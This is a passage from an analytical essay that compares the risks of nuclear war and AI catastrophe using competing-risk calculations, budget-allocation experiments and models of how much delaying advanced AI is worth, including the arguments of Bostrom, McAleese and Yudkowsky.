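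The medical comparison also fails because civilisation may survive a nuclear war. Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* shows that when disasters would leave people alive but poorer, the threat of others can justify paying more to avert one, because each further loss hurts more when people are already poorer. This does not apply to an AI catastrophe, which would leave nobody free to enjoy the benefits of having avoided a nuclear war.

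### When the causes are related

Like most such estimates, Keyfitz's assumes that the causes of death are independent. People saved from cancer are probably more prone to other diseases than average, so Keyfitz regarded the estimated gain as an upper limit. The same applies to the calm and tense worlds in the previous section, where the risks are not independent. If they were, removing nuclear war would lower the total by 13.0 points. It lowers the total by only 10.1 points, because most of the prevented wars would have happened in the tense world, where AI catastrophe is also likely.

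Keyfitz raised a more basic objection to dividing deaths by cause. If cancer and heart disease are two ways in which ageing cells fail, curing either may achieve little, and researchers should work on ageing itself. Hostility between great powers could similarly underlie both AI catastrophe and nuclear war. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that may not be an existential risk but makes an existential catastrophe more likely. A count of first events gives a risk factor no share. Yet if the tense world became as safe as the calm one, the total risk would fall from 46.7% to 22.1%. That drop of 24.6 points is more than twice the effect of removing nuclear war and almost as large as the 26.2 points from removing AI catastrophe.

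These three effects add up to 60.9 points, which is more than the total risk, because some catastrophes would be prevented by removing either the hostility or the event itself. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* warns that the fractions of a disease attributed to different exposures can similarly add up to more than 100%, even if the exposures don't reinforce one another. Removal effects are therefore not shares of the total risk and should not be rescaled to look like shares.

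### When AI comes sooner

When the total risk is divided by which catastrophe comes first, each share depends on timing as well as danger. Suppose the nuclear hazard stays at 0.5% a year for 50 years from the end of 2026, and advanced AI arrives on a known date with a 40% chance of immediately causing a catastrophe. In this example, the safe arrival of AI doesn't change the nuclear hazard, and a nuclear war doesn't change AI's arrival date or its 40% chance of causing a catastrophe.

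| AI arrives at the end of | Nuclear war comes first | AI catastrophe comes first | Nuclear share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2066 | 20.5% | 32.7% | 39% |
| 2036 | 15.2% | 38.0% | 29% |
| 2028 | 13.7% | 39.6% | 26% |

The total risk is 53.3% in every row. Removing nuclear war would always lower it by 13.3 points, and removing AI catastrophe would always lower it by 31.2. Bringing AI forward from 2066 to 2028 changes only which catastrophe comes first in futures that would have had both. If AI were due in 2086, after the end of the forecast, the nuclear share would be 100%. Moving that date to 2066 would cut the nuclear share by more than half, even if the forecaster had learned nothing new about nuclear weapons.

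Nuclear war's share of the total risk can fall even as the danger of nuclear war grows. If the nuclear hazard in the running example rose from 0.5% to 0.6% a year while the AI hazard rose from 1% to 2%, the chance that nuclear war comes first would fall from 17.6% to 16.8%, and nuclear war's share of the total risk would fall from 33% to 23%. But the net probability of nuclear war would rise from 22.1% to 25.9%.

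People can make the same mistake in the other direction with health statistics. In 2014 cancer was the leading cause of death in 22 American states, having overtaken heart disease in many of them. Cancer had become less deadly, but it moved up the ranking because the death rate for heart disease fell faster. The Associated Press (2016) reported that the cancer death rate had fallen by 23% since 1991, and the rate for heart disease by 46%.

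Raw counts can also be misleading. *Heart disease and cancer deaths*, a projection for the United States from 1969 to 2020, predicted that the number of men dying of cancer would rise by 91.1%. Lower risk alone would have reduced the number by 33.5%, but a larger and older population more than offset this reduction.

Removal effects are steadier than first-event shares when only the timing changes, but they also depend on the size of the other danger. If the AI hazard doubled to 2% a year and the nuclear hazard stayed at 0.5%, removing nuclear war would lower the total by 8.1 points instead of 13.4. A similar effect may have occurred in Japan, where the gain in men's life expectancy from eliminating cancer rose from 2.02 years in 1965 to 3.84 in 1995, according to *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy*. Part of the increase may have come from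 men who would once have died of strokes living long enough to get cancer. Comparing nuclear hazards, or net probabilities over the same number of years, is a better way to tell whether nuclear danger itself has changed.

### Which figure to use

The first-event figures are useful for describing what we should expect to happen. In the running example, the first catastrophe is twice as likely to come from AI as from nuclear war, but eliminating the risk of nuclear war would not reduce the total risk by a third.

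The removal effect is the right figure for a policy that eliminates one risk entirely. A settlement that made nuclear war impossible and changed nothing else would lower the chance of either catastrophe by 13.4 percentage points, about a quarter of the total.

Most policies only reduce a hazard slightly, and their value needs a separate calculation. Suppose a policy cuts the nuclear hazard by a small fraction δ throughout the period. The cumulative nuclear hazard H₁(t) falls by δH₁(t), so the chance of avoiding both catastrophes, S(t), rises by approximately

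δ × H₁(t) × S(t).

In the running example, H₁ is 0.25 and S is 47.2%, so a 1% cut in the nuclear hazard lowers the total risk by 0.12 percentage points. H₂ is 0.5, so a 1% cut in the AI hazard lowers it by 0.24 points. Keyfitz derived a similar measure for life expectancy, partly because doctors are more likely to prevent 1% of cancer deaths than all of them. The effects in that measure add up exactly across causes, unlike the effects of removing each cause completely.

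In the running example, dividing the benefit of eliminating a hazard by 100 would overstate the benefit of a 1% reduction by about 14% for nuclear war and 30% for AI catastrophe. Removing the first 1% of the AI hazard is worth 0.24 points, while removing the last 1% is worth 0.39, because by then more futures survive long enough to benefit.

If both hazards are constant, cutting each by the same small percentage lowers the total risk in proportion to its first-event share, here in a ratio of one to two. This does not always hold. In the example with a known arrival date, cutting the nuclear hazard by 1% lowers the total risk by 0.12 percentage points, and lowering the chance that AI goes wrong from 40% to 39% lowers it by 0.78 points. These reductions are the same whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2066, although the nuclear share is 26% for 2028 and 39% for 2066.

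## Choosing between AI and nuclear work, and judging delays to AI

A charity might have to choose between lowering the risk of nuclear war and lowering the risk of AI catastrophe, each by one percentage point. If the two risks are independent, lowering the larger one raises the chance of avoiding both by more, though often only slightly more.

Let s₁ be the chance of avoiding nuclear war over some period if AI catastrophe were impossible, and s₂ the chance of avoiding AI catastrophe if nuclear war were impossible. Each is one minus a net probability. The chance of avoiding both is s₁ × s₂. If a project raises s₁ by a small amount x, the chance of avoiding both rises by x × s₂, to (s₁ + x) × s₂. The same improvement in s₂ raises it by x × s₁. Progress on one risk is therefore worth its size multiplied by the chance of avoiding the other.

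Suppose the chance of avoiding AI catastrophe is 90% and the chance of avoiding nuclear war is 99%. Raising the chance of avoiding AI catastrophe by one percentage point adds 0.99 points to the chance of avoiding both, and raising the chance of avoiding nuclear war by one point adds 0.90, so the AI improvement is worth 10% more. In the running example, the chances over 50 years are 60.7% for avoiding AI catastrophe and 77.9% for avoiding nuclear war, so the AI improvement is worth 28% more.

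But equal reductions in the two risks rarely cost the same. In the running example, a given sum is better spent on nuclear work if it would cut the nuclear risk by at least 1.3 times as many points as it would cut the AI risk.

### How people divide a budget

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested whether people follow this rule. They gave six problems to each of 2,072 Americans recruited online. In each problem, participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent disasters to minimise the chance that any of them happened. Participants knew how likely each disaster was and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that likelihood.

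The best answer depends on a ratio that Elga and colleagues call complacency. It is the current chance of surviving a risk, divided by how much the whole budget would add to that chance. The money should go to the risk with the lowest complacency. Spending raises that risk's complacency, and once it matches the next lowest, the two should share the rest equally, and so on until the money runs out. If T is the budget and k risks receive money, risk i gets

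vᵢ = T/k + (c̄ − cᵢ),

where cᵢ is the complacency of risk i and c̄ is the average for the k funded risks.

Suppose the whole budget would raise the chance of avoiding nuclear war from 78% to 80%, or the chance of avoiding AI catastrophe from 61% to 62%. Nuclear war has a complacency of 78/2, or 39, and AI catastrophe has 61/1, or 61. All the money should go to preventing nuclear war, and it would take 22 budgets of this size before any should go to AI. Few people would guess this, since AI is the larger danger and splitting the money looks prudent.

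The rule can favour improvements that look unimpressive. Elga and colleagues give an example with survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the overall chance of survival is then 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

Participants spread their money too evenly. They responded fairly well to how much difference the money would make, but gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. When the researchers fitted a simple formula to the answers, the weight on the effect of spending was about four-fifths of what the best allocations implied, and the weight on survival chances was about a quarter.

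Rewording the problems did not help. In one version the researchers described everything as a chance of survival, and in another they also gave the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance. In both, the weight on survival chances dropped to about a tenth of the best value. The version with multiplying factors seems to have confused people, since 59% failed the check question, compared with about a third in the other versions. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with how far it would reduce the total risk.

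Members of the public may divide imaginary money differently from how officials divide real budgets. The problems were also set up so that the last dollar spent on a risk achieved as much as the first. In practice, the best projects usually get money first, so later dollars achieve less and it makes sense to spread money across risks to some extent.

### Does the rule matter for realistic risks?

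Grilo, whose analysis of extinction forecasts came up earlier, objected in an online discussion that the problems were unrealistic. One gave three disasters probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which left humanity less than a 0.1% chance of surviving them all. Grilo thinks the real risks are at most 10% each. If so, the chance of surviving each one is at least 90%, and multiplying by it has little effect on the value of reducing another. A funder can then add up the reductions in risk and pay for whichever project offers the largest reduction per dollar.

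Elga agreed that the difference is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%. He calculated the 10% in the example from survival chances of 90% and 99%, and found that it rises to about 24% if the 90% falls to 80%. How much the rule matters therefore depends on whose forecasts a funder believes. The next table treats several pairs of figures from earlier sections as independent net probabilities.

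| Forecast | Nuclear risk | AI risk | Extra value of an equal gain on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts, by 2100 | 8% | 12% | 5% |
| Ord, for the century from 2020 | 0.1% | 10% | 11% |
| Running example, over 50 years | 22.1% | 39.3% | 28% |
| Someone who expects an AI catastrophe | 8% | 60% | 130% |

Grilo is right given the estimates from the tournament experts and Ord. Nobody can estimate a grant's effect to within 11%, so the funder should spend the time working out what each project would achieve. But for someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 60%, leaving out the rule would make nuclear work look more than twice as valuable as it is.

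People also misjudge smaller risks, according to *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*. In its experiment, participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction", which meant losing their bonus and earning nothing more. They could pay a small sum to halve the chance in that round, and pay again to halve it again. They spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones, and went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. The risk in each round was no higher than Grilo's 10%, but over 100 rounds a player who never paid would almost certainly have lost everything. A yearly risk of nuclear war builds up in a similar way.

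### When one success makes another more valuable

Under the product rule, anything that makes nuclear war less likely also makes work on AI safety more valuable. In the running example, reducing the chance of AI catastrophe by one percentage point raises the chance of avoiding both by 0.78 points. If nuclear war became impossible, the same reduction would raise it by a full point.

Economists have studied this pattern in public health. *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) argues that governments may undervalue a vaccination or screening programme if they count only deaths from the disease it targets. People who are less likely to die of one disease have more to gain from avoiding others, so they may take better care of themselves. An earlier version, *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (Dow, Philipson and colleagues,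 1997), reports evidence of this effect from the United Nations' Expanded Program on Immunization. The causes of death had no biological link, so people's behaviour was the likely connection.

The economist Chang showed that these extra benefits depend on certain conditions. Without them, health investments can become substitutes, so people who spend more on one spend less on another. Likewise, a government that felt safe from nuclear war might decide that the future was worth protecting from AI, or it might conclude that it had done enough about catastrophes. The gain from 0.78 points to a full point does not depend on how governments react, but a further gain from changed behaviour would.

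Martin and Pindyck show that averting a catastrophe may be worth the cost on its own but not alongside averting others. In one example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless someone averts them. People would give up 40% of their consumption to avert one, but only 60%, rather than 80%, to avert both, because each sacrifice leaves them poorer and makes the next one harder to bear. If averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test on its own, but people do best by averting just one. In another example, with three catastrophes, the first is the best choice if only one can be averted, yet the best policy overall is to avert only the other two.

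For ordinary grants this hardly matters, because AI safety research and arms control cost a tiny fraction of world income. Martin and Pindyck confirm that the usual test works when projects are small and not too numerous. But if a permanent ban on advanced AI meant giving up a large part of future income, a government would have to judge it together with its other expensive efforts to prevent catastrophes.

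### What a year's delay buys

Delaying advanced AI can improve one factor in the product at the expense of the other. It gives safety researchers more time, so AI is less likely to go wrong when it arrives. But if safe AI would end the danger of nuclear war, a delay also leaves the world exposed to that danger for longer.

In 2022 McAleese made a simple comparison between the existential risk that delaying AI would remove and the risk it would add. The reduction came from the guess, described earlier, that AI risk starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point with each year of safety research. The added risk came from Ord's estimates of existential risk per century, which are about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, with natural dangers adding little. These total about 0.003 percentage points a year, so a year's delay removes about 300 times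 as much risk as it adds. McAleese noted that, if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years without building up much risk from them.

McAleese did not recommend waiting that long, because other new technologies could be far more dangerous than nuclear war. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other man-made risks come to about 8% for the century, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the century, they would add another 0.09 percentage points a year and cut the ratio from 300 to about 11.

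McAleese defended the rough inputs by pointing out that the risks differ by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough. That defence is fair if we count only nuclear wars that would permanently destroy humanity's potential, but the nuclear risk from waiting is hundreds of times higher for someone who wants to avoid any nuclear war.

To see how the answer changes, suppose that AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives today, and that safe AI would end the danger of nuclear war at once. If AI arrives today, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 50%. The table shows how many percentage points a one-year delay adds to that chance.

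| Yearly hazard while waiting | AI risk falls by 1 point a year | AI risk falls by 0.1 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003%, McAleese's figure | +1.00 | +0.10 |
| 0.1%, nuclear catastrophe according to the tournament's nuclear experts | +0.95 | +0.05 |
| 0.5%, any nuclear war in the running example | +0.75 | −0.15 |
| 2.5%, the dangerous transition in an earlier example | −0.26 | −1.14 |

Delaying AI helps as long as the yearly fall in AI risk is greater than the nuclear hazard multiplied by the chance that AI would go well. At McAleese's rate of progress, delay would do harm only if the nuclear hazard were above about 2% a year. If progress were ten times slower, that threshold would fall to about 0.2% a year.

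The table treats a nuclear war as just as bad as an AI catastrophe, which is an extreme assumption. With a hazard of 0.5% and progress of 0.1 percentage points, a year's delay raises the chance of nuclear war by 0.5 points and lowers the chance of AI catastrophe by 0.1 points. Delay is then worthwhile for anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is more than five times as bad as a nuclear war. An AI catastrophe that caused human extinction would easily be that much worse if most nuclear wars were limited.

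The table also assumes that safe AI makes nuclear war impossible. If deterrence instead continued as before, the risk of nuclear war would be the same with or without advanced AI, so delaying AI would not increase it. The nuclear argument against delay is therefore only as strong as the case that AI would bring peace, which many deterrence specialists doubt.

How a delay comes about may matter more than how long it lasts. Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire. Countries might accuse one another of cheating and come into conflict, or development might move into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. On the table's assumptions, a pause would do more harm than good, even at McAleese's rate of progress, if enforcing it raised the nuclear hazard from 0.5% to 2.5% a year. An agreement that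 calmed an AI race could instead lower both risks.

### The case for speed

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely, even if it is dangerous at first. In their simplest model, the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain in the long run however fast technology advances. If it eventually falls that far, faster progress means less time at the dangerous levels. For example, at a nuclear hazard of 0.5% a year, the chance of war is 22.1% if the dangerous stage lasts 50 years and 11.8% if it lasts 25.

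Stopping altogether would be the worst choice in this model, because the world would stay at a dangerous level of technology forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning to the technology of 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

Their second argument is that people become willing to pay more for safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The hazard may therefore rise and then fall as an economy grows, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the safer period closer. In a 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

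These arguments apply better to nuclear war, a state risk, than to the arrival of superintelligence. The 2024 model gives no general answer when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than having it. Suppose that doubling the speed of development multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ. Development takes half as long, so the total risk is multiplied by about 2^(ζ − 1) when risks are small. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, just as pulling the trigger faster in Russian roulette doesn't change the risk if the number of pulls is fixed. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises the total risk by about 41%.

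AI probably has a ζ above 1 if safety research needs years that money cannot replace. At McAleese's rate of progress, superintelligence would have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived after 10 years of research and a 30% chance after 20. With a nuclear hazard of 0.5% a year, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 57% with a 10-year wait and 63% with a 20-year wait. If research reduced the AI risk by only 0.1 percentage points a year, the 10-year wait would be slightly better, with a 49% chance of avoiding both compared with 47%.

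The simplest model also requires all technologies to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while the dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. A policy that sped up AI but not the methods for controlling it would be closer to this counterexample than to their main case.

They also say that their argument is not against regulating risky technology. Growth helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner, and they assume that governments choose their safety policies well. A participant in a forum discussion of an earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objects that countries will keep paying for wars and dangerous technology, however rich they are, if they fear that a rival will conquer them. Several of the world's richest states have kept nuclear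 weapons for generations, which supports the objection.

### Counting people who are alive today

McAleese's comparison counts only existential catastrophes. Bostrom's 2026 paper asks what would be best for people who are already alive, most of whom will die of disease or old age unless medicine improves enormously. His simplest model gives them an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With safe superintelligence, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

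(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the promised medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

The 97% figure is a poor guide to what a government should accept, because it rests on an average that ignores how years of life are distributed among people. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. The same inequality would then favour a launch certain to kill 96% of people, as long as the rest lived for 1,400 years. He doesn't recommend this, and his later models give less weight to very long lives and more to people who are badly off.

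Bostrom then lets safety improve over time. Let p₀ be the AI risk today, r the yearly rate at which it falls, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the death rate after a safe launch. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no delay at all if the result is negative. A similar formula gives the best delay for someone who only wants to avoid catastrophe. That person replaces m₀ with the yearly hazard h while waiting, sets m₁ to zero, and stops waiting once the AI risk has fallen to h / (h + r).

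The next table applies both formulas to an AI risk that starts at 50% and falls each year by either 2% or 10% of what remains. The 2% rate matches McAleese's fall of one percentage point in the first year, but gives smaller falls after that.

| Aim | Yearly risk while waiting | Best delay if AI risk falls 2% a year | Best delay if it falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid existential catastrophe, with McAleese's state risks | 0.003% | 288 years | 71 years |
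| The same, with other new technologies spread over the century | 0.09% | 122 years | 39 years |
| Avoid any nuclear war or AI catastrophe, counted equally | 0.5% | 46 years | 23 years |
| Give people now alive the most years of life | 2.5% | None | 9 years |

This table is not a sound basis for planning a 288-year delay, but it shows how much the preferred delay depends on the aim. Two people who agree on every probability but have different aims can disagree about whether to launch today or wait for centuries.

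The "none" in the last row is less certain than it looks. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year to get an average of 40 more years of life, which would mean about 205 million deaths annually in a world of 8.2 billion people. The actual number is about 62 million, based on his own figure of 170,000 a day. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so fewer would die during the first few years of a delay than the model implies.

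Suppose delaying superintelligence by a year lowers the chance that AI kills everyone from 50% to 49%. That saves an expected 82 million lives. If superintelligence launched today had a 50% chance of going well and would then prevent all ordinary deaths immediately, the delay would also result in an expected 31 million deaths. Nuclear war would add about one million more, assuming a 0.5% chance of war each year and, hypothetically, an average war that kills 5% of humanity. By this rough count, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers AI risk by one percentage point, but not if it lowers it by only 0.1 points, which would save about 8 million lives.

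For people alive today, ordinary illness and ageing make up nearly all of the case for hurrying, and nuclear war is a small part of it. Giving weight to future generations strengthens the case for delay. Someone who regards extinction as ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive would value a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of extinction as much as saving 82 million lives, and so would favour the delay even with slow progress.

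Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the first capable system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety work to go fastest just after that system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it to help them. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom has acknowledged that he originally planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk as well, but left that for work that "might never get done".

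A late pause would also fall in the years when nuclear war may be most likely. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 2.5% a year, and the first year of a pause cuts AI risk from 20% to 15% but the second cuts it only to 14%. If safe AI would end the nuclear danger, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 80% with no pause, 82.9% with a one-year pause and 81.8% with a two-year pause. Someone who considered a nuclear war a tenth as bad as an AI catastrophe would still want the second year.

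### Ranking AI extinction above nuclear war

In a March 2023 article in *Time*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments should prioritise preventing extinction by AI over preventing a full nuclear exchange. He wanted an international ban on large AI training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres. He thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to uphold the ban, though he did not propose that anyone start one.

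The argument depends on several premises. One, which Yudkowsky believed, is that superhuman AI built under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone. Another is that a nuclear war, however terrible, would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. The threat of force would also have to reduce the risk from AI by enough to justify the added risk of war.

Many people could accept that extinction is worse than a nuclear war and still reject the policy. Suppose that enforcing a ban would add 10 percentage points to the risk of a full nuclear exchange, and that the exchange would kill half of humanity. If we count only the lives of people now alive, the ban would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 5 points to be worthwhile. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster, and expects the ban to work, would expect a reduction many times larger.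 Someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI at 10%, and thinks the ban would halve it, would expect a reduction of exactly 5 points and should be indifferent.

If only human survival counts, the ban has to achieve much less to be worthwhile. If one full nuclear exchange in a hundred led to extinction, the extra 10 points of war risk would add only 0.1 points to extinction risk. Even the person who started at 10% should then favour the ban by a wide margin.

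Bostrom is replying to the later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which calls for an indefinite global ban. He answers that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will die anyway. On his simplest measure, even a 95% chance of annihilation would not justify giving up superintelligence forever, because a 5% chance of 1,400 more years averages 70 years, compared with 40 without superintelligence. At a 98% chance of annihilation, the average would be only 28 years. But this measure compares launching now with never launching, and Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

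Force also might not work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could reliably destroy a rival's AI programme, and Bostrom warns that a ban without tight global enforcement could leave development to the least cooperative states. If a strike delayed a rival by six months but caused it to hide its data centres and abandon safety rules, the strike would have raised the risk of nuclear war and might have raised the risk from AI as well. A credible threat might instead persuade every state to sign a treaty without any use of force. Estimating the policy's value therefore requires a probability for each of these outcomes, which Yudkowsky's ranking of the two catastrophes does not provide.
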